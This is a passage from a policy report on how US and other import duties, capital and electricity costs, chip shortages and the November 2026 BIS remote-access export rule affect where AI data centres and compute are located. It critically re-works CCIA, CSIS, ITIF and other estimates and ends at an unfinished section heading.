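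The total cost to data centres would still be small. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* puts the cost of the building, power and cooling at about $10 million per megawatt, or $2 billion for a 200-megawatt site. If 30 percent of that went on imported equipment taxed at 15 percent, the duty would be $90 million. The whole site, including servers, would probably cost close to $6 billion, so the duty would add about 1.5 percent.

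American trade groups have backed the proposed tariffs on excess production, according to USTR (EconoTimes, *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production*, 2026). Gundermann argues in a CSIS analysis, *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026), that the tariffs will make it harder for the United States to deal with global overcapacity.

### Servers from Mexico

Mexico supplied roughly 70 percent of US server imports between 2019 and 2022, according to CSIS, but in 2025 the United States imported more servers from Taiwan ($86 billion) than from Mexico ($80 billion). Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn run many of the Mexican plants. They bring in chips and boards from Asia, build and test the machines, and truck them to the United States.

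USTR included Mexico in its investigation but has not yet made a finding about the country. If that remains so, a Mexican plant could buy Taiwanese fans and power supplies, build them into a rack and send it to Texas without paying the new American tariff. The plant would have an advantage over one in Texas as long as Mexico's own duty on the parts was below 15 percent.

A broad Section 232 tariff would probably apply to every country, as the January duty already does. Importers pay the January duty on top of any preferential rate, so the North American trade agreement doesn't exempt a Mexican server containing H200s from it. A chip could be taxed twice, once when it enters the United States and again when it returns inside a Mexican server, because importers can't reclaim the duty on chips they re-export.

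The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that Mexican servers are a bad target for tariffs. According to its October paper, *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the United States imported 9 percent fewer processing units from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, while the average value per unit rose about three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24 percent from a year earlier, and value more than doubled. CCIA concludes that the trade deficit with Mexico is growing because servers are getting more expensive, and that a tariff would only raise their price further.

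The figures are useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A "unit" in customs statistics can be a small office server or a large machine full of AI chips, so fewer units can contain far more computing power. The price of a given amount of computing power may well have fallen. Luzio and Greenstein had to adjust Brazilian computer prices for quality for the same reason. The import figures show that Mexican plants now build much more valuable machines, which makes them more important to American AI than they were in 2019.

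### How CCIA gets to $900 billion

The most prominent estimate of what a broad tariff would do also comes from CCIA. It first appeared in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026), which assumes a 25 percent duty on chips and everything containing them, with no exemption for data centres.

The first part converts the duty into a tax on construction:

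78% of spending goes on IT equipment × 80% of the equipment is imported × 25% duty = 15.6%

So CCIA treats about 62 cents of every dollar spent on a data centre as subject to tariffs. Its 78 percent equipment share comes from a market research firm. CSIS uses figures from the consultancy McKinsey that put servers, storage and networking at about 65 percent, which would lower the tax to 13.1 percent. The 80 percent import share is the midpoint of a WTO range of 70 to 90 percent. It may be too low for servers, since CCIA says the United States imports more than 95 percent of them.

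A tariff on chips alone would cost less than one on whole servers. CSIS estimates that chips account for 54 percent of data-centre spending, and I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported an industry study in June that also put the share above half. If the United States imports 60 percent of the chips it uses, as CSIS assumes, a 25 percent duty on chips would add about 8 percent to construction costs. That estimate is probably too low for AI chips, because nearly all of them come from Taiwan. The plausible range is therefore roughly 8 to 16 percent, and CCIA's figure is near the top of it.

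The second part predicts how builders would respond. CCIA divides them into three groups and assumes how much of each group's planned spending would be cancelled, delayed past 2030 or moved abroad:

| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share assumed lost | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Independent developers and AI cloud companies | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
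| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| All | 100% | | 20 points |

In June CCIA applied this 20 percent to $2.25 trillion of planned spending from 2026 to 2030, which put $450 billion of investment at risk, or $90 billion a year. In October it moved the period to 2027–2031 and raised planned spending, which doubled the investment at risk to $900 billion. If the 20 percent is unchanged, planned spending is now about $4.5 trillion. The higher estimate reflects more planned building and adds no new evidence about how builders respond to tariffs.

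The 40 percent assumed for independent developers matters most because it accounts for 12 of the 20 points. CCIA's reason for it is that these companies borrow most of the money and their shareholders expect to earn between 11 and 19 percent a year, so higher costs could wipe out the profit. A simple example supports this. Suppose a developer spends $100 million, borrows $70 million of it at 8 percent over ten years and expects a 15 percent return on the rest. The project has to bring in about $16.4 million a year after running costs. If costs rise by 15.6 percent and income stays the same, the return falls to about 4 percent, too low for any sensible investor to go ahead.

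But the developer can restore its return by charging customers 15.6 percent more. Every data centre in the country would face the same duty, and customers are short of compute, so rents would probably rise. CCIA assumes that server makers would pass nearly all of the duty on to builders. Its figure of a 40 percent loss makes sense only if builders could pass on much less to their own customers. Customers could turn to data centres abroad, which limits how far rents can rise, but nobody has measured that limit.

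CCIA offers only one case, the cancellation of a 600-megawatt project in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026. That happened under financial strain and before any broad tariff. The case shows that large projects can collapse, but not how many a 15.6 percent tax would stop.

CCIA's estimates for smaller tariffs also fit badly with its explanation that the harm comes from using up a developer's profit margin, because a small tax should then do very little. CCIA estimates that a 1.9 percent tax would cost $16 billion a year, which by its own method means losing about 3.6 percent of planned investment. That is more estimated damage per percentage point of tax than in the 15.6 percent case.

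The total changes a great deal with the assumptions. Using the same $4.5 trillion:

| Assumption about builders | Investment lost |
|---|---|
| CCIA's rates | $900 billion |
| Independent developers respond like the largest cloud companies | $495 billion |
| Every group responds half as much | $450 billion |
| Every company keeps its budget and buys less | $0, but 13.5% less is built |

The last row uses the fixed-budget formula from the first section, *t*/(1 + *t*). It distinguishes two meanings of "investment", the money spent and the servers bought. If a company spends the same amount but gets fewer servers because the US government collects part of the money as tariffs, it has not moved anything abroad.

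CCIA also estimates that each dollar of lost investment reduces American output by about one dollar. It counts 65 cents of every dollar spent on data centres as American value added, including the profits that companies such as Nvidia make on chips fabricated in Taiwan, and then multiplies by 1.7 for indirect effects. Nvidia would earn the same profit on a chip installed in Ireland, so a project that moves abroad reduces American output less than one that is cancelled. CCIA does not separate the two, although only cancelled projects reduce the amount of compute worldwide.

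### Other estimates

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) uses a different method. Like ITIF's growth forecasts, it assumes that spending falls by 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. With CCIA's 15.6 percent price rise, data-centre spending would fall by about 20 percent, almost exactly what CCIA assumes, which gives CCIA's figure some support. But the 1.3 percent figure describes IT goods in general, whose buyers could often keep an old computer for another year. A company competing to train a larger model is likely to care less about price.

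ITIF's own results are hard to use. It estimates that a 25 percent tariff kept for ten years would reduce GDP by a cumulative $1.6 trillion and cut consumption of IT goods by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion. The two consumption figures imply that Americans buy only about $48 billion of IT goods a year, less than a third of what they spent on servers from Mexico and Taiwan alone in 2025.

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calculated that the tariffs then in force and proposed would add $75 billion to $100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years, the equivalent of 15 to 20 large data centres. That is about $5 billion per data centre, so CSIS seems to have divided the extra cost by the price of a data centre. The result is the number of data centres the extra money could have bought, which is little guide to how companies would respond to the tariffs.

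The more recent CSIS brief estimates that a 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them would raise the cost of the American build-out by $1.44 trillion, or 53 percent. This estimate appears to apply the tariff to every chip, although the brief also reports that the country imports only 60 percent of them. Exempting chips imported on their own, but not servers, would reduce the added cost by only about 20 percent, because most imported chips arrive inside other products. A tariff that exempted companies with operations or pledged investments in the United States would add very little to the cost of data centres. Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have all made such pledges.

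This last version is closest to what Lutnick has described. If he gets it, CCIA's $900 billion estimate applies to a tariff that the government may never impose. CCIA paid for the CSIS brief, so the two are not independent, but here CSIS's finding weakens CCIA's case.

These studies all estimate the cost of a tariff on AI servers and then assume how builders would respond; none measures how builders have responded to an actual tariff.

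### Moving the factories instead

Supporters of protection would reply that tariffs are meant to bring chip factories to the United States, and that losing some data centres is acceptable. CSIS cites TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, as saying that chips cost 50 percent more to produce in Arizona than in Taiwan, so a 25 percent duty looks too small to close the gap.

For AI chips, though, the duty could more than offset higher US production costs. Nvidia's gross margin in its 2025 financial year was 75 percent, so a chip it sells for $30,000 costs it roughly $7,500 to make. If production costs were 50 percent higher in the United States, making the chip there would add $3,750, while a 25 percent duty on the full price would add $7,500. Nvidia would then save money by making the chip in the United States, provided that a factory there had spare capacity.

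The harder problem is time, because a new American chip factory takes more than three years to go from permit applications to first production, about a year and a half longer than in Taiwan, according to CSIS. A tariff imposed in 2027 would therefore tax data centres until about 2030, and might lead to new American production after that. CSIS recommends exempting data centres for five years, then introducing tariffs that rise as American production grows. This would give chipmakers the same incentive without taxing data centres in the meantime.

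### Who qualifies for an exemption

The January proclamation defines an American data centre as a site with more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand for AI. Traditional data centres need 5 to 10 megawatts, and advanced ones about 200. At $10 million per megawatt, the smallest site that qualifies costs about $1 billion, excluding servers.

The exemptions for research, government bodies and start-ups help some smaller buyers. The proclamation defines a start-up as an "emerging growth company", a category in securities law that covers most young companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. An established hosting company, bank or hospital chain with a 20-megawatt AI site might not qualify for any of these exemptions. It would then owe 25 percent on H200s, while Microsoft could import them duty-free for a large site. White & Case adds that the rules do not specify how importers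 should prove their intended use, and companies with customs departments will find this easier to handle.

A small company can now avoid the problem by buying a chip outside the two bands, but it couldn't do so under a broad tariff with the same threshold. CCIA calculates that a company building a smaller site for $1 billion would pay about $156 million in duty, while a competitor building a larger site would pay nothing on the same equipment. Small companies could rent capacity from large ones instead, but they would then depend on companies they often compete with. CCIA asked the government in October to drop the threshold.

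A quota linked to American production would also favour large companies, because those that can promise factories, or whose suppliers can, would get their chips duty-free. A small cloud company would depend on its server maker to pass on some of its quota. Both designs would probably leave most of the country's compute where it is and give a few owners a larger share of it.

### An untested threat

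One can take the exemptions as evidence that tariffs would move data centres. American officials have taxed steel, cars and furniture but repeatedly left out servers, and the exemption list for Taiwan includes goods on which tariffs might damage the whole economy. The largest cloud companies already have sites in Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf, and could expand them if building at home cost 15 percent more.

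But this is evidence only of what officials believe, and the companies with the most to lose have lobbied them heavily. Because of the exemptions, hardly anyone has paid a tariff on an AI server for an American data centre, so there is no record of how companies react. The United States would probably have attracted most of the building even with tariffs, since it has the largest AI companies and many of their customers.

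The US tariffs on metals are a partial test of whether tariffs change where data centres are built. Since 2025 the United States has charged 50 percent on steel, aluminium and many copper products, and CSIS says that even American-made cooling systems contain 30 to 60 percent imported parts. Companies have kept building data centres in the country. But metals are a small part of the cost of a data centre, and in April 2026 the government excluded server racks and boards carrying AI chips from these tariffs, so this is weak evidence of what a duty on servers would do.

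The threat of a broad chip tariff offers a little more evidence. Since late August, companies ordering servers for 2027 have known that they might have to pay a 25 percent tariff on them. CCIA's figures suggest that planned American spending still roughly doubled between June and October, though the period covered also moved by a year. Spending plans should have shrunk if the tariff risk alone drove companies abroad. Builders may not believe the threat, or may expect to keep their exemption. They may also have imported some goods early to avoid a later duty, so the $143.2 billion from the first half of the year may be a poor guide to what they would buy under a tariff.

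A broad tariff that kept the 100-megawatt threshold would be a better test of whether the duty affects what companies build. If it does, many companies should start announcing sites slightly above 100 megawatts, and few should announce sites just below it.

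## How much import duties matter beside capital, power and export licences

The United States has exempted nearly all AI servers from its new tariffs, and ITA members have promised to charge no duty on them. Where the chips have gone gives some idea of how much that promise helps a country.

### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China and the remaining 18 percent in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates these shares from customs records and data on the chips that countries make for themselves. The shares are estimates, because customs codes don't separate AI racks from office computers, and smuggled chips can be counted in the wrong country.

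*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of known AI clusters and finds that about 75 percent of it was in the United States and 15 percent in China in March 2025. China's share was about 40 percent at the start of 2022, but the dataset covered so few systems that this peak may not be real. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

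Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, measure the electrical capacity of data centres of all kinds, facility by facility. They expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, while China has more than 24 and Latin America about 2. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China | All others |
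|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, March 2025 | Performance of known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Everlyn and colleagues, end of 2026 | Power capacity of all data centres | 50% | 22% | 28% |

The last row looks the most even because it includes ordinary data centres, which host websites and company records and may contain few AI chips.

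In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins at Oxford made the first map of the AI chips that public cloud companies offer in each country. They call the few countries with chips suited to developing advanced models the Compute North. The Compute South has only chips suited to running finished models, and the Compute Desert has none. They mapped chips by country because a state can more easily impose its rules on hardware inside its own territory. The map leaves out chips that companies and governments keep for their own use, so it could class a country with a large private cluster as a Compute Desert.

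### Whether duties fit the map

ITA members almost never charge duty on servers, but their shares of the world's compute range from most of it to almost none. The European Union had less than 5 percent of advanced AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The study found no large AI cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea, although South Korea was an original ITA member and makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Kenya charges no duty on servers and has very little AI compute.

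Countries with both high duties and plenty of compute are harder to find. Brazil comes closest, with the largest data-centre industry in Latin America, ahead of Mexico and Chile, which charge little or no duty. But Chile probably has more capacity per person, and the whole region has less than 2 percent of global capacity.

Most countries that charge high duties are also poor, so either poverty or duties could explain their lack of compute. A regression that includes both income and duties could separate the two effects, but the available regressions study how many people use AI, and none includes tariffs. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) shows that the share of people who use AI rises closely with GDP per person, as access to electricity and the internet does.

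*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tests whether countries adopt AI faster when more of their work is of a kind that AI can do. On its own, this exposure strongly predicts adoption in three separate datasets. When the regression also includes income per person and the share of white-collar jobs, however, the coefficient in the Microsoft data, for example, falls from 204 to −12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any estimated effect of tariffs would have to hold up under the same controls, which would be difficult to test because almost every rich country charges the same rate on servers.

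Policies other than tariffs also affect where companies build data centres. Researchers at CITP, a British centre for trade policy research, find that a few small financial centres known as tax havens have the most data centres per person. They suggest that where data centres are built may also depend on a country's alignment with the United States or China. Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that rules on sending personal data abroad shift data-centre investment between countries.

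### What a duty costs beside interest and electricity

The duty can be compared with a buyer's other costs by turning each into an amount per year. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to buy AI equipment and repays the loan in equal instalments over five years. Each instalment is

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

where *r* is the interest rate. At 8 percent the company pays $250.5 million a year. A 10 percent duty makes the loan a tenth larger and adds $25 million to each payment. If the company has to borrow at 13 percent instead, the payment rises to $284.3 million, or $34 million more, the same as a duty of 13.5 percent.

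The 8 percent rate is realistic for the largest companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that capital costs big technology companies about 6 percent a year after inflation. The 13 percent rate is a guess at what lenders might charge a smaller company, or one in a country they consider risky.

Electricity for $1 billion of IT hardware costs about $19.7 million a year at a typical American site, based on Epoch AI's figures. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $30 billion of IT hardware for each gigawatt of server power, so $1 billion buys hardware that draws about 33 megawatts. Epoch AI's model of the site assumes that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to this, that the servers run at 71 percent of capacity on average, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Annual use is then about 236 million kilowatt-hours. British industrial users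 pay roughly three times the American price, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which would add $39.4 million a year.

| Change | Added cost per year | Duty that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent duty | $25.0 million | 10% |
| Interest at 13 percent instead of 8 | $33.9 million | 13.5% |
| Electricity at twice the US price | $19.7 million | 7.9% |
| Electricity at three times the US price | $39.4 million | 15.7% |
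| Interest at 13 percent and electricity at three times the US price | $73.3 million | 29.3% |

The interest gap is larger than this because a company also has to finance the building and its power equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, these cost about $470 million for every $1 billion of hardware. If the company repaid that over 15 years, the higher interest rate would add $18 million a year. That makes the whole interest gap equivalent to a duty of about 21 percent, and raises the combined figure in the last row to about 36 percent.

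A duty above 30 to 36 percent would therefore outweigh a large disadvantage in interest and electricity combined. Hardly any government charges that much on servers, but some have considered it. In 2025 President Trump proposed a 100 percent tariff on semiconductors, which CSIS thought could raise the price of AI servers by as much as 75 percent. An increase of that size would add $188 million a year to the cost of $1 billion of equipment.

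Duties of 10 to 15 percent are also large enough to matter. Brazil's average duty of 12.3 percent on computer products would add $31 million a year to the example, nearly as much as five percentage points of interest on the same equipment. Duties explain little about where AI compute is located, mainly because most countries with serious plans for AI data centres don't charge these duties.

Expensive capital also matters less to some buyers than to others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* suggests, based on Anthropic's expansion, that financing is unlikely to hold back the leading AI companies in the near term. The newsletter SemiAnalysis argued that the American tariffs of April 2025 would affect the country's AI build-out mainly by making capital harder to raise, and would have little effect on the cost of hardware.

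### Waiting for power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put a price on time as well. They model a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years in ten countries, and for the American site they estimate how much value each setback would destroy:

| Setback | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
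| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |
| 5 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan | $43 million |

Opening late is expensive because a site this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and each new generation of chips lowers what customers will pay for older chips. Companies that develop their own models also lose time for training and research.

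All ten countries in the model belong to the ITA, so duties on servers explain almost none of the differences between them. The main factor is the time from a project's approval to its first operation, which averages about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, which ranks last. Although India charges no duty on servers, the data-centre company Colt needed six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months.

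These timelines are rough, and for most countries outside the United States they rest on a few projects and a good deal of judgement. They leave out early site selection and permitting, and politics can add much more delay. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, describes the cancellation of a large project in Virginia as a sign that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips.

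The tariff estimate, however, is too low to use as a general guide. It assumes a 20 percent duty and that buyers pay 60 percent of it, which raises prices by 12 percent. At Epoch AI's prices, a 100-megawatt site holds about $3 billion of IT hardware, so the duty would add $360 million to the cost of the first set of chips. The model replaces chips every four years, so a lasting duty would apply to three sets. If every set cost the same, the total would be about $870 million today at the model's 6 percent discount rate, more than the cost of a year's delay. Most of the difference between this total and the estimate is probably because Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply the duty only to servers assembled in Taiwan, and they may also allow for tax relief.

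On these assumptions, a lasting duty that raised the price of all servers by 7.5 percent would do as much damage as a year's delay. A rise of about 12 percent would do as much as the 18-month gap between Germany and the United States. A country could therefore undo much of the advantage of a fast grid by taxing servers as Brazil does, but only if the tax applied to the companies that build at this scale, which usually get exemptions.

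Duties on other equipment can also cause delay. A new data centre often needs large transformers, which in North America take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list uncertainty about tariffs among the reasons for the wait. A transformer costs little compared with the servers it feeds, so a duty on it adds little to the budget, but a supplier that puts off an order because of a possible tariff can leave the whole site without power.

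### Scarce chips and refused licences

The figures so far assume that anyone who pays the price gets the chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). When manufacturers can't fill every order, they choose among customers, and a large customer with repeat orders is an easy choice. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

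A modest duty matters less to buyers during a shortage. Suppose a rack sells for $3 million, and a bank that can't get one would pay up to $4 million. A 10 percent duty costs the bank $300,000, while an earlier delivery slot is worth up to $1 million. Abolishing the duty wouldn't get the bank its rack any sooner. If the shortage ended, the same duty would matter more, because price would again decide who bought.

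One can estimate what a refused export licence costs a buyer from the price of a substitute. For Chinese companies, the best-known substitute is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that it costs about $8 million, compared with $2.6 million for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and does almost twice as many operations per second. Each unit of computing power therefore costs at least 54 percent more, equivalent to a Chinese duty of at least 54 percent on Nvidia's product. The Huawei system also draws about four times the power, so it uses at least twice as much electricity for the same work.

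The actual cost is even higher, because Huawei can't make enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so many Chinese buyers can get only a little compute or none.

China has about 43 percent as much data-centre power as the United States but has received only about 14 percent as much AI compute, according to the first table. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes ordinary data centres and the second counts only chips delivered since 2022. But China charges no duty on most chips and builds data centres quickly, so export controls on chips are the most likely cause of the gap. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the 60 largest AI sites were Chinese in July.

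A shortage of chipmaking capacity can also become a reason to refuse an export licence. To get an American licence to sell H200s to China, an exporter has to show that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

### What the WTO simulation assumes

Supporters of open trade may cite the WTO's simulation, in which AI raises poorer economies' incomes by 15 percent by 2040 if they catch up technologically, but by only 8 percent if they don't.

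The size of the gain depends on how much catching up the model assumes. Shipena's *AI trade gains could lift low-and middle-income economies* gives the WTO's figures for two cases. With better policy alone, low-income economies gain 11 percent, middle-income ones 12.4 percent and high-income ones 12.2 percent. With faster technology adoption as well, low-income economies gain 15.3 percent and middle-income ones 14.4 percent.

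The larger gain assumes that poorer economies close half of the gap in digital infrastructure. According to eTrade for all, catching up in the model also involves a change in the kind of AI people use. Poorer economies gain more from "basic AI", which helps low- and medium-skilled workers, than from "advanced AI", which mostly helps the highly skilled. A government can do little through its customs code to change which kind of AI people use.

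Trade costs fall in the model because AI speeds up customs clearance, translation and supply chain management. The 8 percent and 15 percent scenarios differ in infrastructure and technology, so the gap between them does not measure the gain from abolishing duties.

A country with a fifth as much digital infrastructure per person as the rich countries would have to triple it to close half the gap. Removing a 10 percent duty on equipment would let a fixed budget buy 10 percent more. The country would still need the money, electricity and engineers for the rest.

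Bekkers and Kalachyhin (2025), in the WTO working paper *Through the looking glass*, find that AI adds 13 percent to world GDP over 15 years in their most optimistic scenario. They too expect lower-income economies to benefit more if they strengthen their digital infrastructure and deploy AI broadly. The WTO's model lets countries import AI services, so a country's income can rise without much growth in the number of chips on its territory. The model is therefore poor evidence about where compute will go.

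### Buyers too small for an exemption

Supporters of open trade can fairly reply that national totals and average duties mostly reflect the largest buyers, who can win exemptions, while a software company or a private clinic pays the full rate. A duty could therefore seriously harm small buyers while barely changing a country's total.

Small buyers tend to pay more for capital as well. A small company that buys a $300,000 server, pays a 12 percent duty and borrows the full amount at 13 percent over five years repays $95,500 a year. A large cloud company with a duty exemption and an 8 percent loan would repay $75,100 a year for the same machine, so the small company pays 27 percent more. Half of the difference comes from the duty, which the small company finances at the higher rate.

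Maps of AI compute would not show that a university department gave up on buying a server. Epoch AI covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute with just 86 sites, and satellite images can't reveal abandoned purchases. Data on chip ownership are also a poor guide to who uses AI hardware, because most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI.

The reply is strongest for countries such as Brazil, where the duty is high and the exemptions suit large projects. It is weaker for most ITA members, where small buyers pay no duty and still have little AI hardware. Removing the duty would also not close the gap in the example, because half of that gap comes from interest.

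But a government can cut a duty much faster than it can build power lines or lower the interest rates lenders charge. It could also check whether the cut worked, since import declarations record the value of each shipment. If small buyers are as sensitive to duties as supporters of open trade believe, customs offices should see many more small shipments of servers after a duty falls, even if the country's total compute hardly changes.

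## Rented compute and re-exported chips: what duties and customs records miss

Import declarations can show what small buyers do after a duty changes, but only if the hardware enters the country and customs officers can identify it. Many AI users never import a server because they remotely rent one in another country. When servers do cross a border, customs codes describe them so loosely that the AI chips are hard to trace afterwards.

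### Renting across a border

Suppose a Brazilian software company rents a $300,000 server in Virginia instead of importing one. At a 12 percent duty, Brazilian customs would have collected $36,000 on the import. It collects nothing on the rental because no goods arrive. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. A government can still tax the payment separately from the tariff, as Brazil does with several taxes on imported services.

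A duty on servers therefore raises costs for domestic data centres but not for their foreign competitors. If it makes hosting more expensive in São Paulo, some customers will rent servers in Virginia instead, and Brazil will lose both the duty revenue and the data centre. Banks and hospitals may have to keep their data in the country, and some services need a server nearby to respond quickly, but a company can train a model almost anywhere. This weakens the case for protection. It also slightly weakens the case for open trade, because a small company that can rent abroad suffers less from the duty than the landed cost of a server suggests.

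The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that anyone could in principle rent about 9 million H100-equivalents of compute. (An H100-equivalent is the quantity of any chip that does as much arithmetic as one Nvidia H100.) The estimate starts from the roughly 20 million sold between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the compute set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million. Chinese companies rent only part of this total.

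Until recently, American export controls hardly applied to rented computing power. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

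### The rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, under an executive order.) The rule leaves the old opinions partly in place and controls the chips that go into the data centre, rather than the rental itself.

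Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts wherever its staff work. Officials decide each application case by case.

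"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would add up their TPP. The firm also notes that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content doesn't apply.

The rule also covers chips already in a data centre. An owner who starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the hardware arrives needs a licence, even if someone else originally bought the chips. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

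BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it thinks they pose less of a threat. The exemption will be hard to check because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the company renting them out often can't see what a customer is running.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use the compute. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need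 the other licence to serve Chinese companies above the limit.

BIS also tightened the checks on chip factories, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is meant for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some ways of rebutting that presumption for designers in certain countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had introduced in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This ended the worldwide licence requirement and the control on the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and one licence exception for companies that manufacture them.

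| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for some shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit need a licence to continue |

Countries that tolerate evasion of US export controls may face US import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

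### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack at 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 40,000 (2,500 × 16). At that TPP, the limit is 300 chips. Each rack holds 72, so four racks (288 chips) stay just under the limit and a fifth exceeds it. At the $2.6 million per rack that ChinaTalk reports, four racks cost about $10.4 million.

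| Chip | Operations per second | TPP | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 990 trillion, 16-bit | 15,800 | 760 |
| Blackwell, in a GB200 rack | 2,500 trillion, 16-bit | 40,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra B300 | 15,000 trillion, 4-bit | 60,000 | 200 |

The speed in the last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. Because BIS set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), with each new chip generation a data centre needs fewer chips to reach it.

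One can also estimate how large a model a company could train just under the limit. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips worked at 40 percent of their peak speed for a year, they would do

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is slightly less than 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The largest recent models took more than ten times as much to train. The limit therefore fits the aim of keeping Chinese developers from training leading models on rented chips at a single site, but it leaves them enough compute to adapt existing models or run them for many users.

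The AI Diffusion Rule had a comparable allowance for small purchases, capped at 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That cap is more than twice the new limit, but it applied to chips delivered to a buyer rather than compute that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies.

Enforcement depends on what sellers and data centres know. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects data centres, factories and exporters to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership among their customers. Customs officers can't check this, because the rented chips don't move.

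### Customs as a tracking system

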